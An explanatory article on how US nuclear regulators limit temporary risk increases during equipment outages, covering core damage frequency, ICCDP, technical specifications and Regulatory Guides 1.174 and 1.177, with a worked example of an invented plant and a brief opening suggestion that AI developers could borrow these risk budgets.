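# Limits on temporary risk increases in nuclear plants, and whether AI deployments could use them

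## How taking equipment out of service changes a reactor's risk

Some of a nuclear power plant's safety equipment, such as emergency generators and spare cooling pumps, normally sits idle. Staff must still test and repair it, and they do much of that work while the reactor runs. While a generator is disassembled, the plant has less protection than its designers intended and an accident is somewhat more likely. US plants must keep these temporary risk increases within limits, some from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and some from industry guidance. Several of these limits are based on the extra accident rate multiplied by how long it lasts. AI developers also face periods of added risk, such as when they replace a model or give it new tools, and they could use the nuclear limits as a pattern for budgeting that risk.

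The limits on reactor risk apply to calculated accident rates, not observed ones, because severe accidents are so rare that most plants will never have one, and so harmful that a regulator cannot wait for one before acting. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) contrasts reactors with fossil-fuel plants, whose continuous emissions a regulator can measure and correct as they occur.

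### Core damage and large early release

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, because its fission products keep decaying. The heat falls below one per cent of full power within a day, but in a large reactor that is still many megawatts. Water must keep flowing past the fuel, and most of the pumps that move it need electricity. If cooling stops for long enough, the water boils away and the fuel overheats. White defines core damage as severe damage to the fuel in the reactor, together with the release of radioactive fission products from it.

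Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because the steel boundary of the cooling system and the containment building still separate the fuel from the surroundings. In a large early release, these barriers also fail, or the accident opens a path around them, and a large amount of radioactive material escapes before the authorities can shelter or evacuate people nearby.

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of core damage accidents per year of operation of one reactor, and large early release frequency (LERF) is the same for large early releases. Engineers write these small rates in a compact notation, in which 2.0E-5 a year means 0.00002 a year, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation. The NRC's glossary entry *Core damage frequency* defines the figure in terms of a reactor's operation as well as its design, so a plant's CDF can change from one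 day to the next without any change to the design.

### Redundant trains and shared failures

Designers protect the core by duplicating the equipment that cools it. Each complete set, called a train, might include a diesel generator with its fuel supply, its switchgear and the pumps it powers. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, distinguishes three properties. Redundancy means duplicate equipment, so that the function survives if one set fails. Independence means that the duplicates do not rely on the same supports; two diesels that share a single cooling-water pipe are redundant but not independent. Diversity means that equipment for the same job works on different principles or comes from different manufacturers.

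Independence and diversity matter because a single cause can make several redundant items fail, which is called common-cause failure. The guide's examples of such causes include construction faults, extreme weather and poor maintenance practice.

An invented plant with round numbers shows how much this matters. The plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years, and its cooling pumps then depend on two diesel generators, either of which is enough. Each diesel fails with probability 0.02, so both would fail by chance with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. But both may hold fuel from the same bad delivery, or a mechanic may have made the same mistake on both. Such shared causes add 0.001, which brings the probability of losing both to 0.0014. (A stricter model would subtract the shared 0.001 from each diesel's 0.02 before squaring, but the result, 0.00136, rounds to the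 same figure.) The second diesel therefore makes a total loss of diesel power about 14 times less likely, rather than the 50 times it would if the diesels failed together only by chance.

If both diesels fail, the plant still has a backup pump that needs neither the grid nor the diesels, and that pump fails with probability 0.1.

### How a risk assessment produces a frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) turns figures like these into a CDF and a LERF. The NRC staff count an analysis as a PRA if it sets out the scenarios that lead to an undesired consequence, gives their frequencies, and contains the technical elements listed in an engineering standard. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the NRC divides PRA into three levels, which cover core damage, the release of radioactivity, and the consequences outside the plant.

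Analysts begin with initiating events, which are upsets that require the safety systems to act, such as loss of the grid, a broken pipe, a fire, a flood or an earthquake. For each initiating event, they draw an event tree that branches wherever a safety function may work or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its frequency is the initiating event's frequency multiplied by the probabilities along the path. The tree for loss of the grid at the invented plant has three paths.

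| Path after loss of the grid | Calculation | Times a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel works | 0.03 × 0.9986 | 0.02996 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both diesels fail, backup pump works | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.9 | 3.78E-5 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both diesels fail, backup pump fails | 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 | 4.2E-6 | Core damage |

The probabilities at the branches come from fault trees. A fault tree starts from a failure, here that neither diesel supplies power, and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures any one of which is enough. The tree for the diesels has an OR gate at the top, which joins the shared failure and an AND gate for the separate failures of the two machines.

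A computer then reduces the trees to minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause core damage, and it is minimal if taking away any one event would prevent the damage. Write L for loss of the grid, A and B for the separate failures of the two diesels, C for their shared failure and P for failure of the backup pump. Two minimal cut sets contain L:

- L, A, B and P: 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.2E-6 a year
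- L, C and P: 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 3.0E-6 a year

Their sum is 4.2E-6 a year, the same as the last row of the table. The sum counts some overlapping cases twice, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are this low. The shared failure contributes more than twice as much as two separate failures happening together. A real plant's PRA has thousands of cut sets, but for the invented plant a single figure of 1.58E-5 a year covers all other accidents. Its CDF with everything in service is therefore 4.2E-6 + 1.58E-5 = 2.0E-5 a year. This is the plant's baseline risk, used to measure any temporary increase.

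To calculate LERF from CDF, analysts model how the containment building responds to each core damage sequence, then multiply the sequence's frequency by the probability that a large early release follows. That probability differs between sequences. For example, some containments have fans and sprays that limit pressure. If these run on electricity, an accident that begins with a loss of all power disables them too. LERF therefore does not necessarily rise in proportion to CDF when a diesel generator is out of service.

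### The same plant with one diesel out

Suppose the staff take diesel A out of service for planned work. In the model its failure is now certain, so A has probability 1. The cut set of L, A, B and P shrinks to L, B and P, with a frequency of 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 6.0E-5 a year. The cut set with the shared failure drops out, because the 0.02 for diesel B already covers every way in which that machine can fail. (After an unplanned failure of diesel A the result would be higher, since B might have the same fault.)

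With one diesel out, core damage after a loss of the grid is about 14 times as frequent as before. The frequency of core damage from other accidents stays at 1.58E-5 a year, assuming for simplicity that none of them depends on the diesels. Total CDF is therefore 6.0E-5 + 1.58E-5 = 7.58E-5 a year, which is nearly four times the baseline and an increase of 5.58E-5 a year.

People have long disputed how far to trust such figures. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC staff report, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe two complaints made after the Fukushima accidents of 2011. Critics said that PRAs gave much lower rates of major accidents than a simple count of accidents worldwide would suggest, and that no PRA had predicted the scenario at Fukushima. George Apostolakis, the NRC commissioner who started the project behind the report, was concerned that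 the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and that the second reflected a misunderstanding of what PRA models are for.

The complaint about low estimates has less force for temporary increases than for total CDF, in one respect. The increase is the difference between two runs of the same model, so errors in parts of the model that the outage doesn't affect cancel out. If the invented plant's other accidents were ten times as frequent as estimated, baseline CDF would be 1.62E-4 a year and CDF with one diesel out would be 2.18E-4. The ratio would fall from nearly four to about 1.3, but the increase would still be 5.58E-5. Errors in the parts that the outage affects do change the increase. For example, it doubles if the grid fails twice as often as the analysts think. And a scenario that nobody put in the model adds nothing to either run, even if only the missing diesel could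 have stopped it.

### Average, momentary and accumulated risk

Suppose the plant has one diesel out for planned work on 14 days of the year. The average CDF over the year is

(351 × 2.0E-5 + 14 × 7.58E-5) / 365 = 2.2E-5 a year,

about 11 per cent above baseline. Someone who saw only this figure would conclude that diesel maintenance hardly matters. On each of the 14 days, though, the plant runs at nearly four times its baseline rate, and those days, under 4 per cent of the year, carry about 13 per cent of the year's core damage risk.

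The yearly average is even less informative when outages coincide. If staff also took the backup pump out of service on one of the 14 days, loss of the grid and failure of diesel B would be enough to damage the core that day. Assuming the other accidents do not depend on the pump, CDF for that day would be 0.03 × 0.02 + 1.58E-5, or about 6.2E-4 a year, 31 times the baseline. The yearly average would rise only from 2.2E-5 to 2.4E-5. Planners would want to know about that day, because they might be able to move the pump work to another week without any drawback.

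Momentary risk is the CDF of the plant's current configuration, meaning which equipment is in service, out of service or under test. It is a rate, like the speed of a car, and it changes abruptly whenever staff take equipment out of service or return it. Average risk is the mean of that rate over a year. A plant's overall CDF is normally an average of this kind because it includes an allowance for typical maintenance, but the invented plant's 2.0E-5 assumes that everything is in service.

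Accumulated risk is a probability, calculated by multiplying the momentary rate by the time the plant spends at it. Over the 14 days with one diesel out, the invented plant accumulates a core damage probability of 7.58E-5 × 14/365, or 2.9E-6. It would have accumulated about 0.8E-6 over the same days with both diesels in service, so the outage adds 2.1E-6. For a single allowed outage, this increase is called the incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP), and the NRC's guidance for such outages relies on it. The weakness of a limit on accumulated risk alone is that it would treat this outage the same as about 31 hours with a diesel and the backup pump both out, which also adds 2.1E-6, even though the momentary risk is much higher during those 31 hours.

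### What the NRC's reference values are for

The NRC's standard for judging whether a CDF of 2.0E-5 a year is high or low goes back to its 1986 safety goals. White gives the two numerical goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

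Both quantities are hard to calculate and impractical to measure, so the NRC staff derived substitutes. They use a total CDF below 1E-4 a year in place of the cancer goal, and a total LERF below 1E-5 a year in place of the goal on prompt deaths. White describes the derivation of the CDF value as conservative. The staff assumed a large pressurised-water reactor and an accident in which radioactivity escapes past the containment building and nothing reduces it.

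The NRC was slow to apply such numbers to individual plants. It had mostly used what it calls the deterministic approach, in which the regulator picks a set of challenges to safety and decides how the plant must withstand them, without considering how likely each one is. The NRC wrote in its policy statement on PRA (Federal Register, 1995) that before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident it had used probabilities only in special areas, such as tornadoes and nearby aircraft. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA. Equipment outages were an early application. According to Siu and colleagues, NRC staff were considering risk-based arguments for allowing longer outages by the early 1980s.

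The 1995 statement made it general NRC policy to use PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the state of the art allowed. PRA would complement the deterministic approach and defence in depth, which the NRC describes as the use of successive measures to prevent or limit damage. Under the policy, PRA should help remove unnecessary conservatism from the rules and, where appropriate, support new requirements. Estimates should be as realistic as practicable, and the supporting data should be open to public review. The NRC reserved the safety goals for decisions about new requirements on plants in general. When one commenter wanted to use the goals to relieve plants of unnecessary requirements, the NRC replied that for the time being it would not base specific licensing decisions on them.

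The NRC moved partly away from that position in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the guide, the staff compare an individual plant's proposed licence change with values derived from the goals.

| Calculated increase in CDF (per year) | Calculated increase in LERF (per year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1E-6 | Below 1E-7 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of total CDF or LERF |
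| 1E-6 to 1E-5 | 1E-7 to 1E-6 | Considers it only if total CDF is reasonably shown to be below 1E-4 and total LERF below 1E-5 |
| Above 1E-5 | Above 1E-6 | Does not normally consider it |

A change has to satisfy both the CDF and the LERF guideline. The NRC calls the boundaries "indicative values only" because PRA results depend on assumptions and approximations, and its staff also examine defence in depth and safety margins. The law would allow larger increases. The NRC says in the guide that it could in theory have permitted them, but that it chose to permit only small ones because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging.

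These values are for judging lasting changes, not a plant's momentary risk. With one diesel out, the invented plant's CDF is 7.58E-5 a year, which is still below 1E-4. But if its owner asked to run permanently with one diesel, the increase of 5.58E-5 would be more than five times the level above which the NRC does not normally consider a request. If the owner asked instead for a change that led to 14 days a year of work with one diesel out, the average increase would be 2.1E-6, in the middle band, and total CDF would be well under 1E-4. The guideline values would not prevent that change, and they would not limit how high CDF rose on any one of those days.

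The NRC is now revising the rules around these values. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports another proposal, from September, that would also apply to existing plants.

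### Technical specifications

A plant may have one train of a system out of service for a time. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC leaves it to other controls, such as the technical specifications, to limit the exposure to risk during these periods.

Technical specifications are the part of a plant's licence that states what equipment must work and what the operators must do when it does not. Their central element is the limiting condition for operation, which the regulation 10 CFR 50.36 defines as the lowest functional capability or performance level of equipment required for safe operation. For the invented plant, one such condition would be that both diesels can do their job whenever the reactor is at power. One diesel is enough to run the cooling pumps, but the condition requires both in order to preserve redundancy.

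When the staff take diesel A out of service, the plant no longer meets the condition. It may keep running, but the staff must return the diesel to service within the allowed outage time, which the technical specifications set and the NRC now calls a completion time. If they do not, the operators must shut the reactor down or take another action that the specifications set out. The same limit applies whether the diesel broke down or the staff chose to work on it.

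A limit of this kind is easy to follow and inspect because an operator needs only a list of equipment and a calendar. It limits time, so its effect on risk depends on how much risk each hour without the item adds. With one diesel out for planned work, each day adds 5.58E-5 / 365, or about 1.5E-7, to the invented plant's probability of core damage.

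## Measuring a temporary risk increase and setting an allowed outage time

If the regulator limits how much core damage probability one outage may add, dividing that limit by the 1.5E-7 added each day gives the maximum number of days the invented plant's diesel may be out. US plants got their first allowed outage times, such as 72 hours or 7 days, without this calculation.

### Times chosen by judgement

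According to *Risk-based analysis of allowed outage times in nuclear power plants*, a conference paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, engineers had set the existing times mainly by judging how important a component was to safety and roughly how long a repair would take. These considerations can conflict, since an important component may also be slow to repair. *Handbook of Methods for Risk-Based Analysis of Technical Specifications*, by Samanta, Kim and colleagues, explains that a long allowed outage time lets more risk build up, but a short one can lead to a poor repair or an unnecessary shutdown, which also carry risks.

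By 1978 the NRC had listed the lack of an analytical basis for allowed outage times among its generic safety issues. The NRC's *Item B-61* reports a 1979 study of emergency core cooling systems, which inject water into the reactor after a pipe breaks. Testing, maintenance and allowed outages accounted for 30 to 80 per cent of these systems' total unavailability, so the rules on outages strongly affected whether the systems would work when needed. Using Oconee 3 as a typical reactor, the NRC staff estimated that better outage times and test intervals could lower the frequency of core melt after a loss of coolant by 30 per cent, or 2.9E-6 a year. They expected most of the gain to come from testing and maintaining equipment less often.

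A better method became possible once individual plants had their own PRAs. In the mid-1980s the NRC began to grant changes to technical specifications partly on PRA evidence, and in 1990 its commissioners encouraged the staff to move faster. *Research Information Letter* (Beckjord, 1994) listed the methods that the NRC's research office had developed in response, which covered allowed outage times, test intervals, maintenance schedules and requirements to shut down. With the plant's PRA, an analyst could evaluate one requirement in about a week. NUREG/CR-6141, the handbook that Samanta and colleagues summarise, brought the methods together at the end of 1994.

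To assess an allowed outage time, the analyst runs the PRA with the component out of service, runs it again without the outage, and multiplies the difference by the length of the outage. This gives the risk of a single outage, which is multiplied by the number of outages a year to get the yearly risk. Samanta and colleagues also report that the time limits were originally for repairing failures, but plants increasingly used them to take working equipment out of service for planned maintenance while the reactor ran. Planned maintenance recurs, often with several components out at once.

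Beckjord described the calculation methods as an aid to judgement. He warned that they had all the weaknesses of PRA, included no uncertainty analysis of their own, and gave only qualitative help with much of the routine instrumentation in safety systems. An NRC task group had also wanted engineering judgement to remain the primary basis for any change to technical specifications, with PRA as a significant aid.

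### The increase from a single outage

The measure that US plants now use for licensing comes from the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), or Regulatory Guide 1.177. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998 for plants that want to change an allowed outage time or a test interval. It defines the incremental conditional core damage probability as

ICCDP = (CDF with the equipment out of service − baseline CDF) × duration of the single allowed outage.

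CDF is a rate per year, so the duration must be in years. The duration is the full allowed outage time, even if the staff normally finish sooner. For the invented plant with diesel A out for planned work, the difference in CDF is 5.58E-5 a year. The increment therefore reaches 1E-6 after 1E-6 / 5.58E-5 = 0.0179 years, or 6.5 days. With every item in service, the plant would take about 18 days to accumulate the same probability.

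The guide defines the baseline as CDF "with nominal expected equipment unavailabilities", meaning the CDF of a plant undergoing the usual amount of maintenance. The other term in the difference, the CDF with the item in question out of service, also allows for outages of other equipment that the technical specifications permit at the same time.

The invented plant's baseline of 2.0E-5 does not quite follow this definition, because it assumes that everything is in service. Suppose the backup pump is out for maintenance 2 per cent of the time, and no rule prevents that work from overlapping with diesel work. The average probability that the pump is unavailable or fails is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, instead of 0.1. The increase from a diesel outage becomes 6.6E-5 a year, and the accumulated increase reaches 1E-6 after 5.5 days. A rule against pump work during diesel outages would bring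 the time back to a little over 6.5 days. The other calculations here keep the simpler baseline.

The reason for the outage makes a larger difference than the baseline. If diesel A is out because it failed, diesel B may have the same fault. The NRC tells analysts to replace the probability of a shared failure with the probability that the second machine fails given that the first has. At the invented plant, diesel A fails with probability 0.02 and both diesels fail with probability 0.0014, so the probability that diesel B fails given a failure of A is 0.0014 / 0.02 = 0.07, which is 3.5 times the figure for planned work. CDF rises to 0.03 × 0.07 × 0.1 + 1.58E-5 = 2.26E-4 a year, and the increment reaches 1E-6 in about 43 hours. A successful test of diesel B soon after the failure would remove much of this concern. Without one, the allowed outage time of 6.5 days calculated for planned maintenance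 would be too long.

For large early releases, the guide uses the incremental conditional large early release probability (ICLERP), which has the same formula with LERF in place of CDF. Its limit is a tenth of the core damage limit, so it is stricter when more than one in ten of the added core damage accidents would lead to a large early release. If the share were one in five at the invented plant, a diesel outage would reach the release limit in 3.3 days. The calculations here assume a share below one in ten, so the core damage limit is the stricter one.

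The incremental core damage probability (ICDP), which plants use in day-to-day planning, is also a difference in CDF multiplied by a time. Plant staff calculate it for the plant's current or upcoming configuration, using the actual state of other equipment and the configuration's expected duration. ICCDP supports a decision about the licence that will apply to future outages of the item. Nobody knows what else will be out of service during those outages, so the calculation has to use averages for the rest of the plant.

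The change in annual CDF also depends on how often the outage happens and how long it lasts on average. Suppose the invented plant's owner wants to extend a diesel's allowed outage time from 72 hours to 6 days. The new ICCDP would be 5.58E-5 × 6/365, or 9.2E-7. If staff take one diesel or the other out six times a year and the work uses half the allowed time (an example assumption the NRC gives for planned maintenance), the average outage would lengthen from 1.5 days to 3. Annual CDF would then rise by 6 × 1.5/365 × 5.58E-5, or 1.4E-6 a year. Twelve outages a year would double that rise, but the ICCDP would still be 9.2E-7.

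### The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.177

The NRC has one set of limits for permanent changes to an allowed outage time and another for one-time changes.

| Change | ICCDP | ICLERP | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Below 1E-6 | Below 1E-7 | The change must also meet the guidelines on annual CDF and LERF in Regulatory Guide 1.174 |
| One-time | Below 1E-6 | Below 1E-7 | |
| One-time, larger increase | Below 1E-5 | Below 1E-6 | The plant must take effective compensatory measures against the sources of the added risk |

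A permanent change must pass two numerical tests because technical specifications do not usually restrict how often a plant may use an allowed outage time. The ICCDP limit restricts the risk from each outage, and the limit on annual CDF accounts for how many outages there are. A one-time change does not alter the plant's long-term CDF, so the guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174 do not apply directly. The NRC may also know when a one-time outage will happen and what else will be out of service, which it cannot know for every future use of a permanent change.

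The invented plant takes 6.5 days to reach 1E-6, but its licence would probably set a customary period instead. In its guide, the NRC asks applicants to keep to such periods, for example 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours and 7 or 14 days, because they are easier to schedule and audit. A limit of 72 hours gives an ICCDP of 4.6E-7, well inside the guideline, while 7 days gives 1.07E-6, slightly over it. The NRC might still accept 7 days, because it treats its guidelines as approximate.

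An overhaul that took 14 days would add 2.1E-6. This is too much for a permanent change, but it could qualify as a one-time change with compensatory measures. Suppose the plant rents a temporary generator that works only half the time. After a loss of the grid, core damage would then require the temporary generator to fail too, so the frequency of such damage would halve from 6.0E-5 to 3.0E-5 a year. The increase over baseline would fall to 2.58E-5 a year, and the 14 days would add 9.9E-7, just under the lower limit.

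The NRC wants applicants to show the risk with and without such measures, and to explain how they credit them in the calculation. The NRC's examples include testing the remaining train before work starts, limiting simultaneous work on other systems, and improving procedures and training. Once the NRC approves the change, the measures become part of the plant's licensing basis. The staff warn against relying too heavily on procedures, since an applicant can make almost any outage look acceptable by assuming people will carry out the extra precautions perfectly.

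According to notes in the guide, the NRC chose the licensing limits of 1E-6 and 1E-5 to match NUMARC 93-01, the industry guidance on maintenance, which it had already endorsed. That guidance sets a limit of 1E-6 for maintenance under normal work controls and 1E-5 for voluntary maintenance with risk management actions. A plant at the NRC's reference value for total CDF, 1E-4 a year, accumulates a core damage probability of 1E-4 over a year's operation. An outage at the lower limit adds one per cent to that, and an outage at the higher limit adds ten per cent.

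The match with the industry guidance is incomplete, and the industry objected to this while the 2011 revision was in draft. In *Industry Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1227*, Bradley (2009), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, welcomed the new limits for one-time changes but objected that permanent changes had only the single limit of 1E-6. Plants could exceed 1E-6 in their maintenance programmes if they took risk management actions, and he argued that the licence should allow the same, especially for outage times that plants would seldom use. He thought the limits on annual CDF would prevent any large increase over time. The NRC kept the single limit. Bradley's argument is reasonable for outages that are rare, but the technical specifications would not have kept them rare. The annual calculation depends on the applicant's estimate of how often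 the equipment will be out, whereas the ICCDP limit applies to each outage even if that estimate is wrong.

The limits for permanent changes were probably stricter before 2011. Licence applications under the 1998 edition commonly cite an ICCDP limit of 5E-7 and an ICLERP limit of 5E-8, half the later values. At the invented plant, an ICCDP limit of 5E-7 would allow one diesel to be out for 3.3 days, which is enough for the customary 72 hours but not for 7 days.

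The NRC revised the guide again in 2021. According to its notice of issue, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), the staff aligned the treatment of defence in depth with the 2018 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174, adopted the term "PRA acceptability" for the fitness of a risk model, replaced repeated material with references, and explained the difference between temporary and permanent extensions. The notice lists no changes to the numerical limits.

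The NRC tells applicants not to submit requests that rest on PRA results alone, so an ICCDP below the limit is not enough to get a change approved. Applicants must also show that the plant keeps enough defence in depth and safety margin, and NRC staff take operating experience into account. Other countries have used the guide in a similar way. *Risk-Informed Methodology for decision-making on Technical Specifications Allowed Outage Times* (Authén and Cederhorn, 2024), by two Swedish consultants, combines this kind of calculation with a qualitative risk analysis.

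### Outages that interact

Suppose the invented plant also has an allowed outage time for its backup pump. With only the pump out, a loss of the grid damages the core if both diesels fail, so CDF is 0.03 × 0.0014 + 1.58E-5, or 5.78E-5 a year. This is an increase of 3.78E-5 a year, which adds 1E-6 to the core damage probability in 9.7 days. An allowed outage time of 6 days would meet the ICCDP limit for both components, with an ICCDP of 9.2E-7 for the diesel and 6.2E-7 for the pump.

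If both are out at once, though, the increase is 5.96E-4 a year, over six times the sum of the separate increases (9.36E-5). The plant reaches the limit of 1E-6 in under 15 hours, and 6 days would add 9.8E-6, nearly ten times the limit.

The increases do not add up because the diesel and the pump protect against the same accident. Taking out diesel A makes core damage after a loss of the grid about 14 times as frequent, and taking out the pump makes it 10 times as frequent. Taking out both makes it about 143 times as frequent, raising the frequency from 4.2E-6 to 6.0E-4 a year. A and P both appear in the minimal cut set L, A, B and P, so when both are out, L and B are enough to cause core damage. If two items never appear in the same minimal cut set, their increases add up, and working on both at the same time adds no more risk than working on them in different weeks.

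Technical specifications only partly prevent such combinations. They typically require a shutdown if redundant trains of one system are out together, but according to Samanta and colleagues, they do not address, and therefore permit, many combinations of components in different systems. A diesel and a backup pump could easily be one of these combinations, and having both out would break no rule as long as each was within its own allowed outage time.

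Longer allowed outage times also make accidental overlaps more likely. If work takes a diesel out for 14 days a year and the pump out for 7, and nobody coordinates the two, the outages overlap for an average of 14 × 7 / 365, or 0.27 days a year. Doubling the length of both outages quadruples the expected overlap, to about 1.1 days. The NRC points out that such overlaps have little effect on average CDF but can greatly increase CDF while they last.

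Better scheduling can avoid much of this risk without reducing the amount of maintenance. In Beckjord's example, a plant rotated maintenance among its systems over 12 weeks. Risk rose substantially in the first three weeks, and moving the diesel maintenance to a less busy part of the schedule would have reduced the average risk.

Analysts can also miss an interaction because PRA programs discard cut sets whose frequency is below a chosen cutoff, since keeping them all would make the calculation too long. Suppose a discarded cut set has a frequency of 1E-12 a year and contains three components, each with a failure probability of 0.01. If all three are out of service, its frequency rises to 1E-6 a year. The NRC therefore tells analysts to use a lower cutoff when they study several outages at once, and warns them about reusing a list of cut sets from an earlier run.

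### The three tiers

An applicant who calculated only the ICCDP for the diesel would not have dealt with the pump. In Regulatory Guide 1.177, the NRC therefore asks for three kinds of evidence, which it calls tiers.

In Tier 1, the applicant measures the size of the risk increase by calculating the ICCDP, the ICLERP and the changes in annual CDF and LERF, and shows that the PRA is good enough for the purpose. The calculation should cover internal equipment failures, fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards, except any that the applicant can show would not affect the decision.

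In Tier 2, the applicant looks for other outages, tests or conditions that would greatly raise the risk while the equipment is out, and proposes restrictions on them. At the invented plant, an obvious restriction would bar planned work on the backup pump while a diesel is out.

Bad weather could justify another restriction. If a storm made loss of the grid ten times as likely, the risk increase from a diesel outage would be ten times as large, and the plant would reach 1E-6 in about 16 hours instead of 6.5 days. In its defence-in-depth review, the NRC asks whether the plant would schedule voluntary outages when bad weather is forecast.

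Tier 3 is a continuing programme for configurations that nobody identified in advance. There are too many combinations to examine in a licence application. Just 30 components form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and the weather and grid conditions also vary. The plant must therefore be able to assess configurations as they arise. For planned work, staff check for risky configurations before taking equipment out of service. If equipment fails unexpectedly, including while other equipment is out, they make a similar assessment within the time set by the plant's corrective action programme. Plants generally meet this requirement through their Maintenance Rule programmes.

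Tier 2 restrictions apply only to planned maintenance, because a plant cannot postpone a breakdown. If the pump fails while diesel A is disassembled, the plant enters the forbidden combination anyway and must respond under Tier 3.

The risk model for Tier 3 can also be narrower than the one for Tier 1. The NRC requires at least a model of core damage from internal events during power operation, and lets plants treat external hazards qualitatively. In 2009, Bradley argued against extending the full PRA requirements to this tier. He wrote that fire models were still too conservative and would lead plants to take the wrong precautions, and that plants were many years away from being able to include fires and earthquakes in daily assessments. The narrower model is easier to use, but it may omit the hazard that makes a particular outage dangerous. For example, a pump that seems unimportant after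 an equipment failure may be the only one to survive a fire in a certain room.

### Whether a short duration excuses a high rate

A limit on ICCDP alone allows a higher rate for a shorter time. With a limit of 1E-6, the invented plant could stay in each configuration for the following times.

| Out of service | CDF (per year) | Time to add 1E-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pump | 5.78E-5 | 9.7 days |
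| One diesel, planned work | 7.58E-5 | 6.5 days |
| One diesel, after a failure | 2.26E-4 | 43 hours |
| One diesel and the backup pump, planned work | 6.16E-4 | 15 hours |
| Both diesels | 3.02E-3 | 3 hours |
| Both diesels and the backup pump | 3.00E-2 | 18 minutes |

In the last configuration, any loss of the grid leads to core damage because the plant has no other way to cool the fuel. Engineers would not accept that for a quarter of an hour just because the added probability was below 1E-6. If only the expected number of accidents matters, however, 18 minutes in this state is no worse than 6.5 days with one diesel out. Anyone who objects to one but not the other needs a reason besides the product of rate and time.

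One reason is that the duration is a forecast. Repairs can overrun, and the risk an overrun adds depends on the rate. With both diesels and the pump out, one extra hour adds 3.4E-6 to the probability of core damage, which is more than three times the limit. With one diesel out, an overrun would have to last over three weeks to add as much.

The estimated rate also becomes less trustworthy as equipment is taken out of service. While several barriers remain, an unexpected failure of one of them may do no harm. When a single diesel is the only protection left, the estimate depends on that diesel's failure probability, and the plant has no margin for anything the analysts overlooked. The NRC asks for defence in depth as well as a low risk estimate because defence in depth accounts for failure mechanisms that nobody has foreseen.

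A limit on the product alone would also give people a reason to divide a job into short pieces. At the invented plant, 10 hours with both a diesel and the pump out would add 6.8E-7 and meet the limit. Ten separate 10-hour periods would each meet it too, but together they would add 6.8E-6.

US industry guidance on maintenance sets a ceiling of 1E-3 a year on the momentary CDF that a plant should voluntarily accept. The ceiling applies to total CDF, not to the increase, and stays the same however short the outage is. At the invented plant, it would bar planned work on both diesels at once, but not on one diesel and the pump together.

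For most outages the ceiling makes no difference, because the limit on accumulated risk is stricter. If the invented plant ran at exactly 1E-3 a year, it would add 1E-6 in about 9 hours, so for any longer job the 1E-6 limit already requires a CDF below the ceiling. The ceiling matters mainly for jobs of a few hours, which could otherwise meet the 1E-6 limit at a very high CDF, and for jobs allowed to add up to 1E-5, which would take about 3.7 days at the ceiling.

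The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) addresses the problem more directly. It calls a period of raised risk "time at risk" and discusses such periods in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. UK operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ONR's principle on time at risk, they should also have sufficient control of radiological hazards at all times. An operator therefore cannot defend a poorly protected state only by showing that it is brief or that the yearly average risk is low.

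The approaches could lead to different decisions at the invented plant. Suppose the staff want to overlap diesel and pump work for 10 hours. The overlap would add less than 1E-6, and CDF would stay below 1E-3 a year, so neither US number would rule it out, although a Tier 2 restriction might. Under the ALARP standard, the staff would also have to ask whether they could reasonably avoid the overlap. If they could move the pump work to the following week with almost no expense or trouble, they would have to.

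## The Maintenance Rule's duty to assess and manage risk

US plants also have a legal duty to consider such an overlap before the work starts. Paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires them to assess and manage the extra risk from maintenance, even if their technical specifications permit every outage involved. The NRC added this paragraph in 1999, eight years after adopting the rest of the rule for a different purpose.

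### From recommendation to requirement

The NRC wrote the 1991 rule to deal with ineffective maintenance. The press release announcing it, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Requires Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Maintenance Programs* (1991), says owners would have to monitor how well their maintenance worked. An NRC staff paper (1997) explains that good maintenance reduces the number of upsets that require safety systems to act, and makes those systems more likely to work. Good maintenance also prevents failures of ordinary equipment that could start an accident or make one worse, so the rule covers some equipment outside the safety systems. *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes that the rule did not prescribe new maintenance methods.

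The 1991 rule recommended, but did not require, that plants assess the risk of carrying out maintenance. Plants "should" take account of all the equipment out of service and work out the overall effect on safety functions.

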